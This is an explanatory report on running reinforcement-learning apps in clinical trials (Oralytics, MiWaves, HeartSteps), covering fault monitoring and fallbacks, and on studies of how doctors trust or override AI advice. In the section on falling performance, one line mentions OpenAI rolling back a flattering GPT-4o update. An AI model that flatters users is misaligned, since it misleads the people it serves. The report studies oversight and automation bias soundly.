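Oralytics encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. Between September 2023 and July 2024, 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles each used it for 70 days, with an electric toothbrush that records brushing. Twice a day, an hour before the person usually brushed, the policy decided whether to send a prompt. Its inputs were the time of day, the past week's brushing, the number of recent prompts and whether the person had opened the app the day before. The reward was brushing quality in seconds, minus a penalty for prompting someone who had recently had many prompts. Every Sunday, the algorithm updated a single policy for all participants, using all the data so far.

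MiWaves is an app designed to reduce cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25. From March to May 2024, 122 people across the United States each used it for 30 days. Twice a day, the app displayed questions on topics such as sleep and cannabis use, and the policy then determined whether to send a message suggesting a way to change behaviour. The reward was a score from 0 to 3 for engagement with the app. The designers assumed that people who engaged more would use less cannabis. The algorithm updated its policy daily, pooling data across participants but allowing for differences between them.

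Both algorithms sent a prompt with a probability that rose with the estimated benefit but always stayed between 0.2 and 0.8. This randomization makes the records useful for off-policy evaluation. The drawback is that someone who gains nothing from Oralytics prompts still gets at least 28 of them on average over 140 decisions.

### One decision, from toothbrush to log

Deciding whether to prompt an Oralytics user on a Tuesday evening involves several pieces of software that different teams maintain, as Trella, Zhang and colleagues describe in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2025).

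| Link | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The toothbrush records Monday's brushing and uploads it from its dock | An undocked brush uploads nothing |
| Database | A central controller collects the brushing and app data, and the learning service requests them | Too many requests bring back empty replies |
| State | The service works out the facts that the policy uses | Malformed data leave a fact missing |
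| Policy | The policy gives a probability of prompting, such as 0.6 | The service crashes and gives none |
| Action | The service makes a random choice, and the controller passes it to the phone | The controller passes on a blank schedule |
| Outcome | The brush records what the person does next, and the service stores it with the state, action and probability | A storage fault loses the record |
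| Update | On Sunday the service recalculates the policy | A crash interrupts the calculation |

The phone collects new choices only when the user opens the app, so each morning the service prepares a schedule for all of the user's remaining days in the trial. The choices for the first day use current data. Those for the next two weeks assume that brushing stays at its latest level and that the user does not open the app. After that, every choice is a coin flip. The policy therefore has least influence on users who have stopped opening the app, who may most need a prompt.

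### Severity levels

Trella, Ghosh and colleagues sort faults into three levels. A red fault harms participants' experience or the scientific value of the data, and developers have to fix it at once. A yellow fault stops the algorithm from learning or from using its latest policy, but participants still get a reasonable choice, so the repair is less urgent. Developers only have to record a green fault, so that analysts can account for it later. A red or yellow fault that developers have repaired but not yet documented counts as green.

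The Oralytics and MiWaves teams both treated sending too many or too few prompts as a red fault. Oralytics staff checked by hand for anyone who had received a prompt at every decision point for a week, or at none of them. In MiWaves, software emailed the staff if more than 80 per cent of participants got the same choice at one decision point, or if one participant got the same choice at more than 80 per cent of decision points in a week. The software also checked that every probability stayed between 0.2 and 0.8.

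Neither trial recorded an alarm of this kind, which is odd for MiWaves. With 14 decision points a week, the weekly check should flag 12 or more identical choices. Even if every probability were 0.5, this would happen by chance in 1.3 per cent of participants' weeks, or about six times in a trial of this size. The check may have worked differently in practice, or staff may have dismissed such alarms as harmless. A random policy will sometimes look faulty when it is working correctly, so anyone setting a limit like this should first calculate how often it will be exceeded by chance.

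### Fallbacks for choosing and for learning

Oralytics had two fallbacks for choosing actions. If a phone could not get the day's schedule, it used the last one it had stored. If the service could not build a schedule from the policy, it chose each action with a probability of 0.5. MiWaves did not store schedules on phones, so its controller used the 0.5 probability as its first fallback.

Using a coin flip to decide whether to send a prompt is acceptable here because an unnecessary prompt does little harm and the known probability keeps the data usable. Choosing actions at random would be reckless in a cooling plant, so a tested controller takes over there instead.

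The fallbacks for learning protected the policy from bad data and failed updates. Oralytics stored suspect records but left them out of the updates. If MiWaves could not update its policy, it kept using the last one. This worked when the cloud computer ran out of memory during a daily update. The software had not marked the update as successful, so it used the earlier policy after restarting. The next day's update succeeded.

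Oralytics recorded 15 yellow faults. Fallbacks made the choices on about 2 per cent of the trial's 5,530 participant-days, with stored schedules used on 94 and coin flips on seven. The algorithm also excluded suspect data eight times. In MiWaves, coin flips replaced the policy's choices for 37 participants after the algorithm failed to compute an action.

### The faults and who repaired them

The table lists the main faults that the two teams describe.

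| Trial | Fault | Effect on participants or data | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | The learning service crashed twice | Phones used stored schedules | The algorithm's developers restarted it |
| Oralytics | The service lost its database connection three times | Seven people got coin-flip schedules | The developers restarted the database but did not find the cause |
| Oralytics | App data came back empty or malformed | The algorithm left those records out | The algorithm and controller teams changed the requests and corrected the data |
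| Oralytics | The controller did not wait long enough for all the schedules | Some people got blank schedules | The controller team fixed it the next business day |
| MiWaves | The cloud computer ran short of memory | The controller malfunctioned and the algorithm crashed | The controller team added memory and an alarm |
| MiWaves | Staff removed fraudulent participants, but the algorithm still counted them | One participant got the choice meant for another | The controller and app teams fixed it within a day |
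| MiWaves | The controller skipped a decision when a traveller changed time zone and missed the questions | Data were missing for under 3 per cent of decisions | The teams left it alone and excluded the data |
| MiWaves | An empty record stopped the algorithm's clock for a participant | Later decisions used the wrong time of day | The app and algorithm teams added a time label within two business days |

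Most of these faults were in the connections between programs, and the learning method played little part. Some were unlikely to appear in testing. For example, the pilot had only nine participants, and the empty replies began when more people had joined Oralytics and the service's requests exceeded a limit. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) report in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that an alarm about unreadable data led the developers to the limit. The developers then agreed with the controller team on a more efficient way of making requests.

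The Oralytics team built its monitoring in under two months and used broad alarms such as "failed to contact the controller", so its developers spent longer finding the cause of each fault. The MiWaves team learned from this and wrote dozens of narrower checks, which took more work beforehand but made faults quicker to trace.

No alarm caught the blank schedules; staff noticed on a dashboard that very few people had prompts waiting. The stored schedules did not help, probably because the phones had received a new schedule that looked valid. The team classed the fault as green because the error was in the controller and the algorithm was working correctly. A crash that left participants with yesterday's choices counted as yellow, even though getting no prompts is worse for them. Severity levels would be more useful to participants if they depended only on how a fault affects them.

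### Red faults that no fallback can undo

A good fallback turns a red fault into a yellow one because the participant still gets a reasonable choice. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues give two reasons why this is not always possible.

If the database fails to save what a participant did, no fallback procedure can recreate the record. Other faults become visible only after they have caused harm. For example, staff can tell that someone has had too many prompts in a week only when most of the week has passed, and by then they can only prevent further prompts.

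After a memory shortage caused two crashes in the MiWaves trial, the team set an alarm for high memory use. It went off once during the rest of the trial and gave the developers time to add memory. In the Oralytics trial, an engineering fault saved the records of seven of the 79 participants incorrectly, and the researchers had to leave those people out of their analysis. This loss fits the definition of a red fault, but the trial's count of red faults is zero because it includes only faults that the monitoring detected. The fault removed 9 per cent of the participants from the analysis, which was probably a greater loss to the study than all 15 recorded faults combined.

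### Whether the algorithm learned anything

Trella, Ghosh and colleagues also deliberately limit yellow faults to technical failures, such as malformed data, and exclude distribution shift, poor starting values and inefficient learning. An algorithm could therefore pass every monitoring check while learning something false. The 2024 paper on fidelity points out that developers can test an offline policy before deploying it, but can validate an online algorithm only after the trial.

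The Oralytics team looked at how the estimated benefit of a prompt changed in 16 situations. One was a morning when the person had been brushing for about 28 seconds, had received prompts at 45 per cent of recent decisions and had not opened the app the day before. The estimate for this situation rose over the trial, and it looked as if the algorithm had learned that prompts worked there.

The researchers then simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no benefit in that situation. Similar rises appeared by chance, so the apparent learning was probably an accident. In another situation, an evening when the person had been brushing just as badly but had received fewer prompts, the real estimate rose well beyond the simulated ones, so the algorithm had learned something there. An engineer watching the two graphs during the trial could easily have believed that the algorithm was learning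 in both situations.

### Why trials forbid changes

Researchers running a clinical trial usually can't change the reward as soon as they find a flaw in it, as developers of a commercial product can. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) calls the design decisions in such a trial a "one-way door". Researchers register a trial's design in advance, and the United States' National Institutes of Health requires this for trials it funds. Other scientists need to know exactly what treatment the participants received so that they can repeat it. If the designers rewrote the algorithm halfway through, the results would mix two treatments.

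A policy that learns online can still change during a trial, because the registered design includes the rule for changing it, as well as the fallbacks. Developers can also make repairs that restore the intended behaviour, such as adding memory or correcting the time of day. They may not change the reward mid-trial, even if they decide it was badly chosen.

Some of this rule's drawbacks affect the participants, as the HeartSteps activity app shows. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) reports on eight people in a pilot of the app's second version. One of them took fewer steps after the suggestions began, and the algorithm's estimate of the suggestions' benefit fell below zero, but it kept sending them with a probability of 0.2 to 0.4. Another person responded well at first and began to lose interest around 10 July, but the algorithm did not start sending fewer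 suggestions until 16 July. The team could revise the algorithm because this was a pilot. If the flaw had first appeared in the main trial, people like the first participant would have kept receiving useless suggestions until the end.

### The four HeartSteps runs

Research teams make larger changes between runs, in the cycle of online learning, analysis and redeployment that Gazi and colleagues describe. HeartSteps has had four runs. The table combines Gazi and colleagues' account with the one in *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026).

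| Version | Dates | Participants | Place | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From 2015 | 37 healthy, sedentary adults | Midwest | 42 days |
| 2 | January 2019 to February 2020 | 59 adults with stage 1 hypertension | Seattle | 6 months |
| 3 | October 2019 to March 2021 | 60 adults with stage 1 hypertension | Seattle | 9 months |
| 4 | June 2020 to October 2022 | 79 overweight, sedentary adults | Southern California | 12 months |

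Xu and colleagues call the Seattle participants cardiac patients, but Liao and colleagues, who designed the second version, describe them as people with blood pressure in the stage 1 range.

The first version sent suggestions at random with fixed probabilities, so that researchers could measure their effect. It did not learn during the run. The analysis showed that suggestions became less effective the longer people had been in the study. An algorithm that tried only to increase steps in the next half hour would therefore have sent too many suggestions.

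The designers of the second version responded by adding a measure of recent suggestions, called the dosage, to the state:

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + (1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the last decision, otherwise 0)

With five decisions a day, a suggestion's contribution to the dosage falls to 0.77 after a day and 0.17 after a week. The algorithm used the dosage to estimate how much a suggestion now would reduce later activity. It sent a suggestion with a probability equal to the chance that the immediate benefit outweighed this reduction. Dosage is a proxy for fatigue, which the app can't measure, and the late response in the pilot shows that the proxy was imperfect.

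After the move to California, the daily pattern of people's steps changed in a way that no dosage formula could anticipate. In Seattle, steps peaked once a day, between noon and three. In California, during the pandemic, they peaked in the early morning and again in the late afternoon. The average was similar, at 329 steps an hour in Seattle and 350 in California, but 42 per cent of the recorded hours in Seattle contained no steps, compared with 12 per cent in California. Some of that difference may be due to when people wore their trackers, but either way, an engineer who compared only the averages would have missed the change.

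The suggestions themselves may also have stopped working. Xu and colleagues fitted a model to the fourth run and simulated its participants with and without their usual 2.7 suggestions a week. In the simulation, the suggestions reduced total steps by 0.02 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the programme and not to their model, although they warn that the model may not capture true causal effects. If the estimate is right, choosing better moments for the same suggestions would add almost no steps.

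Gazi and colleagues report that the HeartSteps team has removed suggestions that did not work, added sensors and changed the outcome it tries to improve. An early plan for a fifth version uses people's daily commitment to being active as the reward. An online algorithm could not have made these changes itself.

### What to do when performance falls

Operators of any running system need a way to decide whether to wait, repair it, roll it back, retrain it or redesign it. Suppose an app like Oralytics has 25 active users who each brush 14 times a week, and it sends a prompt before a random half of these sessions. Average brushing falls from 70 seconds one week to 63 the next. The operators can rule out causes in this order, starting with the quickest to check.

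1. If the fall could mean that someone is coming to harm, switch to the fallback before looking for the cause. This is unnecessary for a toothbrush but essential for a clinic's cooling.

2. Check the data. If one session in ten failed to upload and the database recorded it as zero, the average would fall from 70 to exactly 63 although nobody's brushing had changed. The remedy is to repair the fault and remove the false zeros. If the algorithm has already learned from them, the developers should restore the policy from before the fault and repeat the updates with clean data. They can do so only if the system saved each version of the policy and the data behind it, as Oralytics did.

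3. Check whether chance could explain the fall. If single sessions vary with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, the difference between two weekly averages of 350 sessions has a standard error of about 4.5 seconds. A fall of 7 seconds or more would then happen by chance about one week in 16, so the operators should wait for another week or two of data. Sessions by the same person resemble each other, which makes chance falls more common than this. Comparing the same people in both weeks avoids mistaking a change in membership for a change in behaviour.

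4. Check whether the fall began with a new version. If it did, and the old version does better under present conditions, roll back. OpenAI did this with its flattering GPT-4o update. Rollback does not help if the world has changed, because the old policy suits the old conditions.

5. Compare what the available actions now achieve in each situation. If a different choice would do better, retrain. If no choice makes a difference, redesign.

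The last step depends on the random prompts. The table shows average brushing time in seconds before the fall and under three explanations for the fall. Each explanation gives an overall average of 63 seconds.

| | Morning, prompt | Morning, no prompt | Evening, prompt | Evening, no prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 74 | 66 | 74 | 66 | None needed |
| Everyone brushes less | 67 | 59 | 67 | 59 | Keep the policy and look for an outside cause |
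| Evening prompts backfire | 67 | 59 | 59 | 67 | Retrain |
| Prompts have no effect | 63 | 63 | 63 | 63 | Redesign |

If evening prompts start to backfire, the dynamics have changed, but the policy can still solve the problem by sending prompts only in the morning. An online learner may learn to do this without help, though perhaps slowly if it keeps learning from all its old records, as Oralytics does.

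If prompts have no effect, more training won't help, because the policy can only choose whether to send one and both choices give the same result. The team has to write new messages, find another way to help, or measure something that shows when a prompt would work. A redesign is also necessary when the reward rises but the outcome it is meant to improve does not. For example, MiWaves users might engage more with the app but smoke just as much cannabis. None of these comparisons would reveal that problem unless the team also looked at cannabis use.

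It is hard to collect enough data to tell these cases apart. Measuring the average effect of a prompt to within 4 seconds, at 95 per cent confidence, takes about 3,600 sessions. Collecting that many from 25 users takes ten weeks, which is how long each person spent in the Oralytics trial. Measuring the effect separately for mornings and evenings would take twice as long. An app with a million users could collect 3,600 sessions in minutes. In a small trial, people can therefore repair data faults during the run, but they will often have to wait until it ends to choose between retraining and redesign.

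The change detectors described earlier can automate part of the third step by signalling when a fall is too large to be due to chance, but they do not show which remedy is needed.

### What the trials automated

Software handled the faults that needed an immediate response, and people did nearly all the diagnosis.

| Task | Oralytics | MiWaves |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting crashes and malformed data | Software | Software |
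| Checking for too many or too few prompts | Staff | Software |
| Choosing when the policy was unavailable | Software | Software |
| Keeping bad data out of updates | Software | Software |
| Finding and repairing the cause | Developers | Developers |

One experienced developer and a junior engineer built the Oralytics learning service, and a single researcher built the one for MiWaves. Both trials also relied on staff to check a dashboard or an inbox every day, since an automatic email about a red fault would have had no effect without them.

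Work between runs is harder to automate, but Xu and colleagues have tried to automate part of it. Before a new run, a team tests possible algorithms on simulated users, but simulators that reuse old records become unreliable when the population changes. They first trained a model on the step counts of about 1,500 people from a national health study, then on the two Seattle runs. To adjust it for California, they used a language model, in place of a human expert, to predict how steps would be spread over the day. They gave the language model only the earlier studies and the plan for the new one.

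The adjusted simulator reproduced daily step patterns in California with an error score of 8.34, close to the 8.30 obtained by comparing real Californian data with each other. The simulator that resampled earlier records was the best of the simpler ones for Seattle but the worst for California, with a score of 10.81. However, the language model missed the early-morning peak. The new simulator also greatly understated how much people differ from one another. It scored about 0.3 on two measures of this variation, where 1 is a perfect match, but the simpler simulators did worse, scoring 0.12 or less.

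This test replayed past runs as if each had finished before the next began, but the California run started nine months before the last Seattle run ended, so its designers could not have used all the data the simulator had. Nobody has yet used the simulator to choose the algorithm for a real run.

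## When operators and users should trust the system

A team has to decide how far to trust a simulator like Xu and colleagues' before letting it choose the algorithm for a real trial. A plant engineer with a recommended set-point, or a doctor with a recommended dose, may face the same kind of decision many times a day. Much of the evidence on how well people make these decisions comes from medicine, where researchers can knowingly show doctors wrong advice and record what the doctors do.

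### Acceptance rates and calibrated trust

Measuring whether trust is calibrated requires counting four kinds of cases, because the system may be right or wrong and the person may accept or override its choice.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | Good decision | Over-reliance: the error gets through |
| Person overrides | Under-reliance: a good choice goes to waste | Good catch |

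Suppose a cooling controller makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right. One engineer overrides only the 50 wrong ones. Another overrides 50 right ones and accepts the rest, including all the wrong ones. Both accept 95 per cent of the recommendations. But if overriding a right recommendation always leads to a worse choice, the first engineer ends up with 1,000 good decisions and the second with 900, fewer than the 950 the controller would have made alone.

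In the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, accepted 568 of 680 correct recommendations and 374 of 748 wrong ones, an overall acceptance rate of 66 per cent. The rejections include 50 unrecorded answers. If the participants responded in the same way to a system that was right 95 per cent of the time, their acceptance rate would rise to 82 per cent, but they would still accept half of its wrong recommendations.

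It also helps to know what people would have decided without the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Doctors switched to the model's answer 64.3 per cent of the time when only the model was right, and kept their own answer 64.6 per cent of the time when only they were right. The advice led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers and change 23 right answers to wrong ones.

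An operator's log may record every override but not whether the operator or the system was right. To find out, someone has to check the results, ask experts to review a sample, or give staff practice cases with planted errors.

### Trust after an update

Staff learn where a controller tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge useless. Suppose the old version of a cooling policy makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, all on humid days. Staff have learned to check every recommendation on humid days, so they catch all 50. The new version makes only 30 mistakes, but makes them on cold mornings, when nobody checks. The policy has improved, yet the number of mistakes that reach the plant has risen from zero to 30.

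Frequent updates also leave little time to gather evidence. If mistakes occur at random, an operator has to see about 300 decisions in a row without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. In a plant with one decision every five minutes, that takes 25 hours. BCOOLER's team retrained its networks every day, so each version would have been replaced at about the time the operators had enough evidence to trust it. Cursor replaces Composer even more often. The company has enough traffic to test each version, but a single programmer may use it for only a handful of tasks before the next one arrives.

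A good record for one version is therefore only indirect evidence about the next, especially since Tanaka and Mahmood found that identical settings can produce both good policies and failures. Evidence about the update process stays useful across more versions. Operators can check whether earlier versions did as well in live use as in tests, and whether the new one has passed the same tests. They can also rely on limits that software enforces on every action, whichever policy chose it. A list of situations where the new version acts differently from the old one would show staff which habits to reconsider.

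The experiments with intensive-care doctors each used a single adviser that did not change, so they do not show how doctors respond to an update.

### Sepsis advice in intensive care

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient. The AI Clinician, a system published in 2018, applied reinforcement learning to the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. It sorts patients into 750 states and recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses for the next four hours, aiming to reduce deaths. Because it learned only from records, its estimates have all the weaknesses of off-policy evaluation.

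Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 written cases each and asked them to prescribe both treatments. Each case came with no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI Clinician's doses, or the AI Clinician's doses with an explanation. The AI Clinician's doses without an explanation shifted fluid prescriptions by about 90 millilitres an hour. Other doctors' doses shifted them by 70, which was not statistically significant. Doctors' attitudes to AI did not predict how closely they followed its advice. Because nobody knew the right doses, the experiment could measure how much the advice influenced doctors but not whether their trust in it was well calibrated.

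*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) is a smaller study of how clinicians use such advice. The researchers asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while choosing treatments for four real patients from hospital records, at moments selected because the AI Clinician disagreed with common practice. Clinicians chose exactly what it recommended about 42 per cent of the time, but they made the same choice 33 per cent of the time without seeing its recommendation, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway.

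Half of the clinicians accepted some parts of the advice and rejected or delayed others. For example, one agreed with a recommendation to give fluid and a vasopressor but wanted to try the fluid first. Seven others ignored the advice throughout, three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two always followed at least part of it. Partial acceptance is a problem for reinforcement learning because an action-value estimates the result of giving the whole treatment and following the policy afterwards. The estimate does not apply if the doctor gives only part of the treatment.

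Some advice looked absurd because of how the designers had defined the system's possible actions. They had divided past fluid doses into groups containing similar numbers of doses, and most four-hour periods involved little fluid. The system could therefore recommend 75 millilitres over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her".

### How doctors responded to unsafe advice

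Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, studied 38 intensive-care doctors in a more realistic setting, a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients. For each patient, the doctor chose doses, saw advice that seemed to come from an AI system, and could then change the prescription. The researchers had written the advice, modelling it on reinforcement learning systems. It was safe for four patients and unsafe for two, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. The researchers then asked whether the doctor would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

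| | Safe advice (152 cases) | Unsafe advice (76 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would let it go ahead | 71% | 17% |
| Doctor would stop it | 29% | 83% |

According to the paper's abstract, 92 per cent of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but that figure includes doctors who would not have stopped the treatment but only asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Stopping a safe treatment was not always a mistake, since several doses can be reasonable in sepsis and a doctor may prefer a different one.

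The doctors changed their prescriptions in 46 per cent of all cases after seeing the recommended doses. How far they moved from their original dose towards the recommended one did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. A doctor who refuses a dangerous dose may therefore still prescribe more than before.

In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had stopped the treatment gave in and let it go ahead. Two doctors are too few to give a reliable rate, but their reversals show that colleagues can weaken a safeguard as well as strengthen it.

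Poor advice can also be less obvious than an extreme dose. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested 228 American critical-care doctors on complicated cases. The adviser looked up the 100 most similar past situations and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate, without using reinforcement learning. The team evaluated the adviser's policy using importance sampling on the records of 6,928 patients. The policy scored higher overall than the original doctors' decisions, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complicated case, where doctors might most want help.

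Five experts had rated every possible treatment for each case without seeing the advice. The table shows how often the doctors picked a top-rated treatment with each form of advice, and how often they would have done so if they had always followed the advice.

| Advice shown | Doctors' choices | Always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
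| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation chose much better treatments than the ones recommended. They were about as likely to adopt a poor recommendation as a good one, but when it was poor they tended to choose a similar treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with a different vasopressor plan, which was often better. A few doctors wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. But the improvement over doctors who received no advice was not statistically significant, so the experiment is stronger evidence that doctors can correct poor advice than that they benefit from receiving advice.

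### Whether explanations help

Retzlaff, Das, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, argue that real-world reinforcement learning can't succeed without explanations. They also argue for human involvement throughout a system's life, which they divide into four phases, each with its own audience.

| Phase | Who needs explanations | What the explanations are for |
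|---|---|---|
| Development | Reinforcement learning specialists | Comparing versions and seeing how design choices affect learning |
| Learning | Specialists and experts in the task | Seeing the current policy and the effect of their own guidance |
| Evaluation | Specialists and experts in the task | Judging whether the policy is ready for use |
| Deployment | End users | Understanding quickly what the system intends and how certain it is |

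Retzlaff and colleagues discuss counterfactuals as one technique for explaining how a different situation would change the system's choice. For example, a forestry robot could show how it would alter its path if it met an obstacle. They want explanations in deployed systems to be short and not distract the user. They expect explanations to help users understand the policy, trust it and judge its safety.

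The intensive-care studies tested explanations mainly in deployment, where the explanations did little to improve decisions. In Nagendran and colleagues' 2023 experiment, the explanation listed the measurements that had most influenced the recommendation. Doctors who saw it changed their fluid doses by 85 millilitres an hour, compared with 90 for those who saw the advice without an explanation. In Sivaraman and colleagues' 2023 study, clinicians rated the advice as more useful and reassuring when it came with the same kind of explanation, but they agreed with it no more often. Asking users whether they like an explanation is therefore a poor test of whether it affects their decisions.

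The simulated ward displayed four kinds of explanation at once. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. They looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 times on average) than when it was safe (704), but almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. If the doctors had used the explanations to work out what was wrong, they would probably have looked at those more as well. The sample was too small to rule out a modest increase in looks at the explanations.

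In Chanda and colleagues' study, the sources shown with an answer influenced doctors, but not always for the better. The table includes only cases where either the doctor's first answer or the model's answer was right, but not both.

| Doctor's view of the sources | Switched to the model's right answer | Kept own right answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None supports the model's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
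| At least one supports it | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Trusting an answer with a supporting source was reasonable on average, but it made the remaining errors harder to catch. For questions that three doctors rated, the model was right 93 per cent of the time when most of the doctors found a supporting source and 66 per cent when they did not. The doctors judged the sources themselves, so some may have seen support because the answer had already convinced them.

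Explanations can also put people off good advice. Some doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' 2023 experiment complained that the measurements listed in the explanations made no physiological sense. That might mean the model was bad, but a model that had found a real pattern unknown to doctors would also produce explanations that looked wrong to them.

The case for explanations is stronger in development and evaluation. BCOOLER's engineers used a kind of counterfactual explanation when they changed one action at a time and compared the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected. They found that the networks were ignoring the actions. The engineers could run many such checks and then rebuild the model, whereas a doctor at the bedside has a few minutes and can only decide what to do about one recommendation. This example comes from engineering practice, not a controlled experiment, but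 it suggests that Retzlaff and colleagues are right about the people who build and test a system, even if explanations do less for its users.

### Automation bias, lost skills and slow takeover

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking for evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent did.

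For half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice for three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the errors lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points. Training did not make the doctors immune to bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it does not show whether training reduced the harm.

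A person who relies on a system for months may also get worse at working without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this in only one study. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4 per cent of the time in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 22.4 per cent of the time in the three months after. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so a change in the mix of patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

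AI may have a different effect on beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the later work of six doctors and found better results among those who had trained with AI, but six people are too few to settle the matter. Cooling plant staff who have left the set-points to a learned controller for two years will have to choose them by hand if it fails, so it would be sensible for them to practise.

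People are also too slow to check every decision a fast system makes. In Sivaraman and colleagues' 2026 experiment, doctors took a median of 106 seconds to decide on a case. The learner in Hamadanian and colleagues' web service chooses a timeout every half second, and DiDi's dispatcher matches drivers and riders every two seconds. Doctors in the simulated ward took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient, including the examination, and a person who takes over from an automatic controller may similarly need to examine the system's state first. Someone who does nothing else can check a cooling plant's decisions every five minutes, but a faster system needs an automatic fallback.

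### Design, training and workload

These weaknesses depend partly on how the system presents its advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, again planting errors in the advice for three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

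This is good evidence that an interface can improve supervision, although the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for other models to spot. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, the models checking it may make the same mistake and show a green light.

A simpler display may help too. In a 2026 experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, doctors shown a single recommendation made significantly better choices than those shown a list of treatments to avoid. The researchers had expected a list of options to leave doctors freer to think for themselves and to limit over-reliance. Some doctors found it frustrating to see conflicting options with similar confidence, and many of those shown treatments to avoid would have preferred to know what to do.

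In the simulated ward, junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70 per cent of cases and senior doctors in 28 per cent. If these requests count as catches, the share of unsafe advice that juniors stopped or referred rises from 79 to 94 per cent, assuming that the senior colleague is available and notices the danger. Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on the technology's limits and the legal position might have stopped two juniors from giving in to the nurse, but they did not test this.

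There is less evidence on workload, which was the reason Google's data-centre operators asked for automatic control. Automatic alerts would let staff attend only to unusual cases, but people learn to ignore alerts when too many are false. In *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026) trained a reinforcement learning policy to choose which of 32 readings to highlight for a person watching four delivery drones. The reward penalises differences between the real readings and what the person believes them to be. A wrong belief about whether a rotor works has a weight of 100, while one about the distance to the target has a weight of 1. Each highlight also carries a fixed penalty, so that the policy does not highlight every reading.

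The policy often highlighted urgent problems and removed the highlight once the simulated person had looked, but it sometimes failed to add one where it would probably have helped. Klößner and colleagues have so far tested it only with simulated eye movements. If it were used in a real control room, the operator would rely on a second learned policy to detect the first one's faults.

Even a well-designed arrangement for people to work with a system may not do better than the system alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed patients more accurately with AI than with ordinary reference sources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. However, they did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either case.

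### What a person can be relied on to catch

People caught most of the errors in the simulated ward, but the conditions helped them. The doctors had one patient at a time and no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had tested the system on live patients. The unsafe doses were also extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have made the doctors look better at stopping unsafe advice than they would be in practice. Software that checked each dose against the patient's blood pressure and other readings could probably refuse many such doses every time. Where engineers can write such a limit, they should use it rather than rely on a person who misses one case in six.

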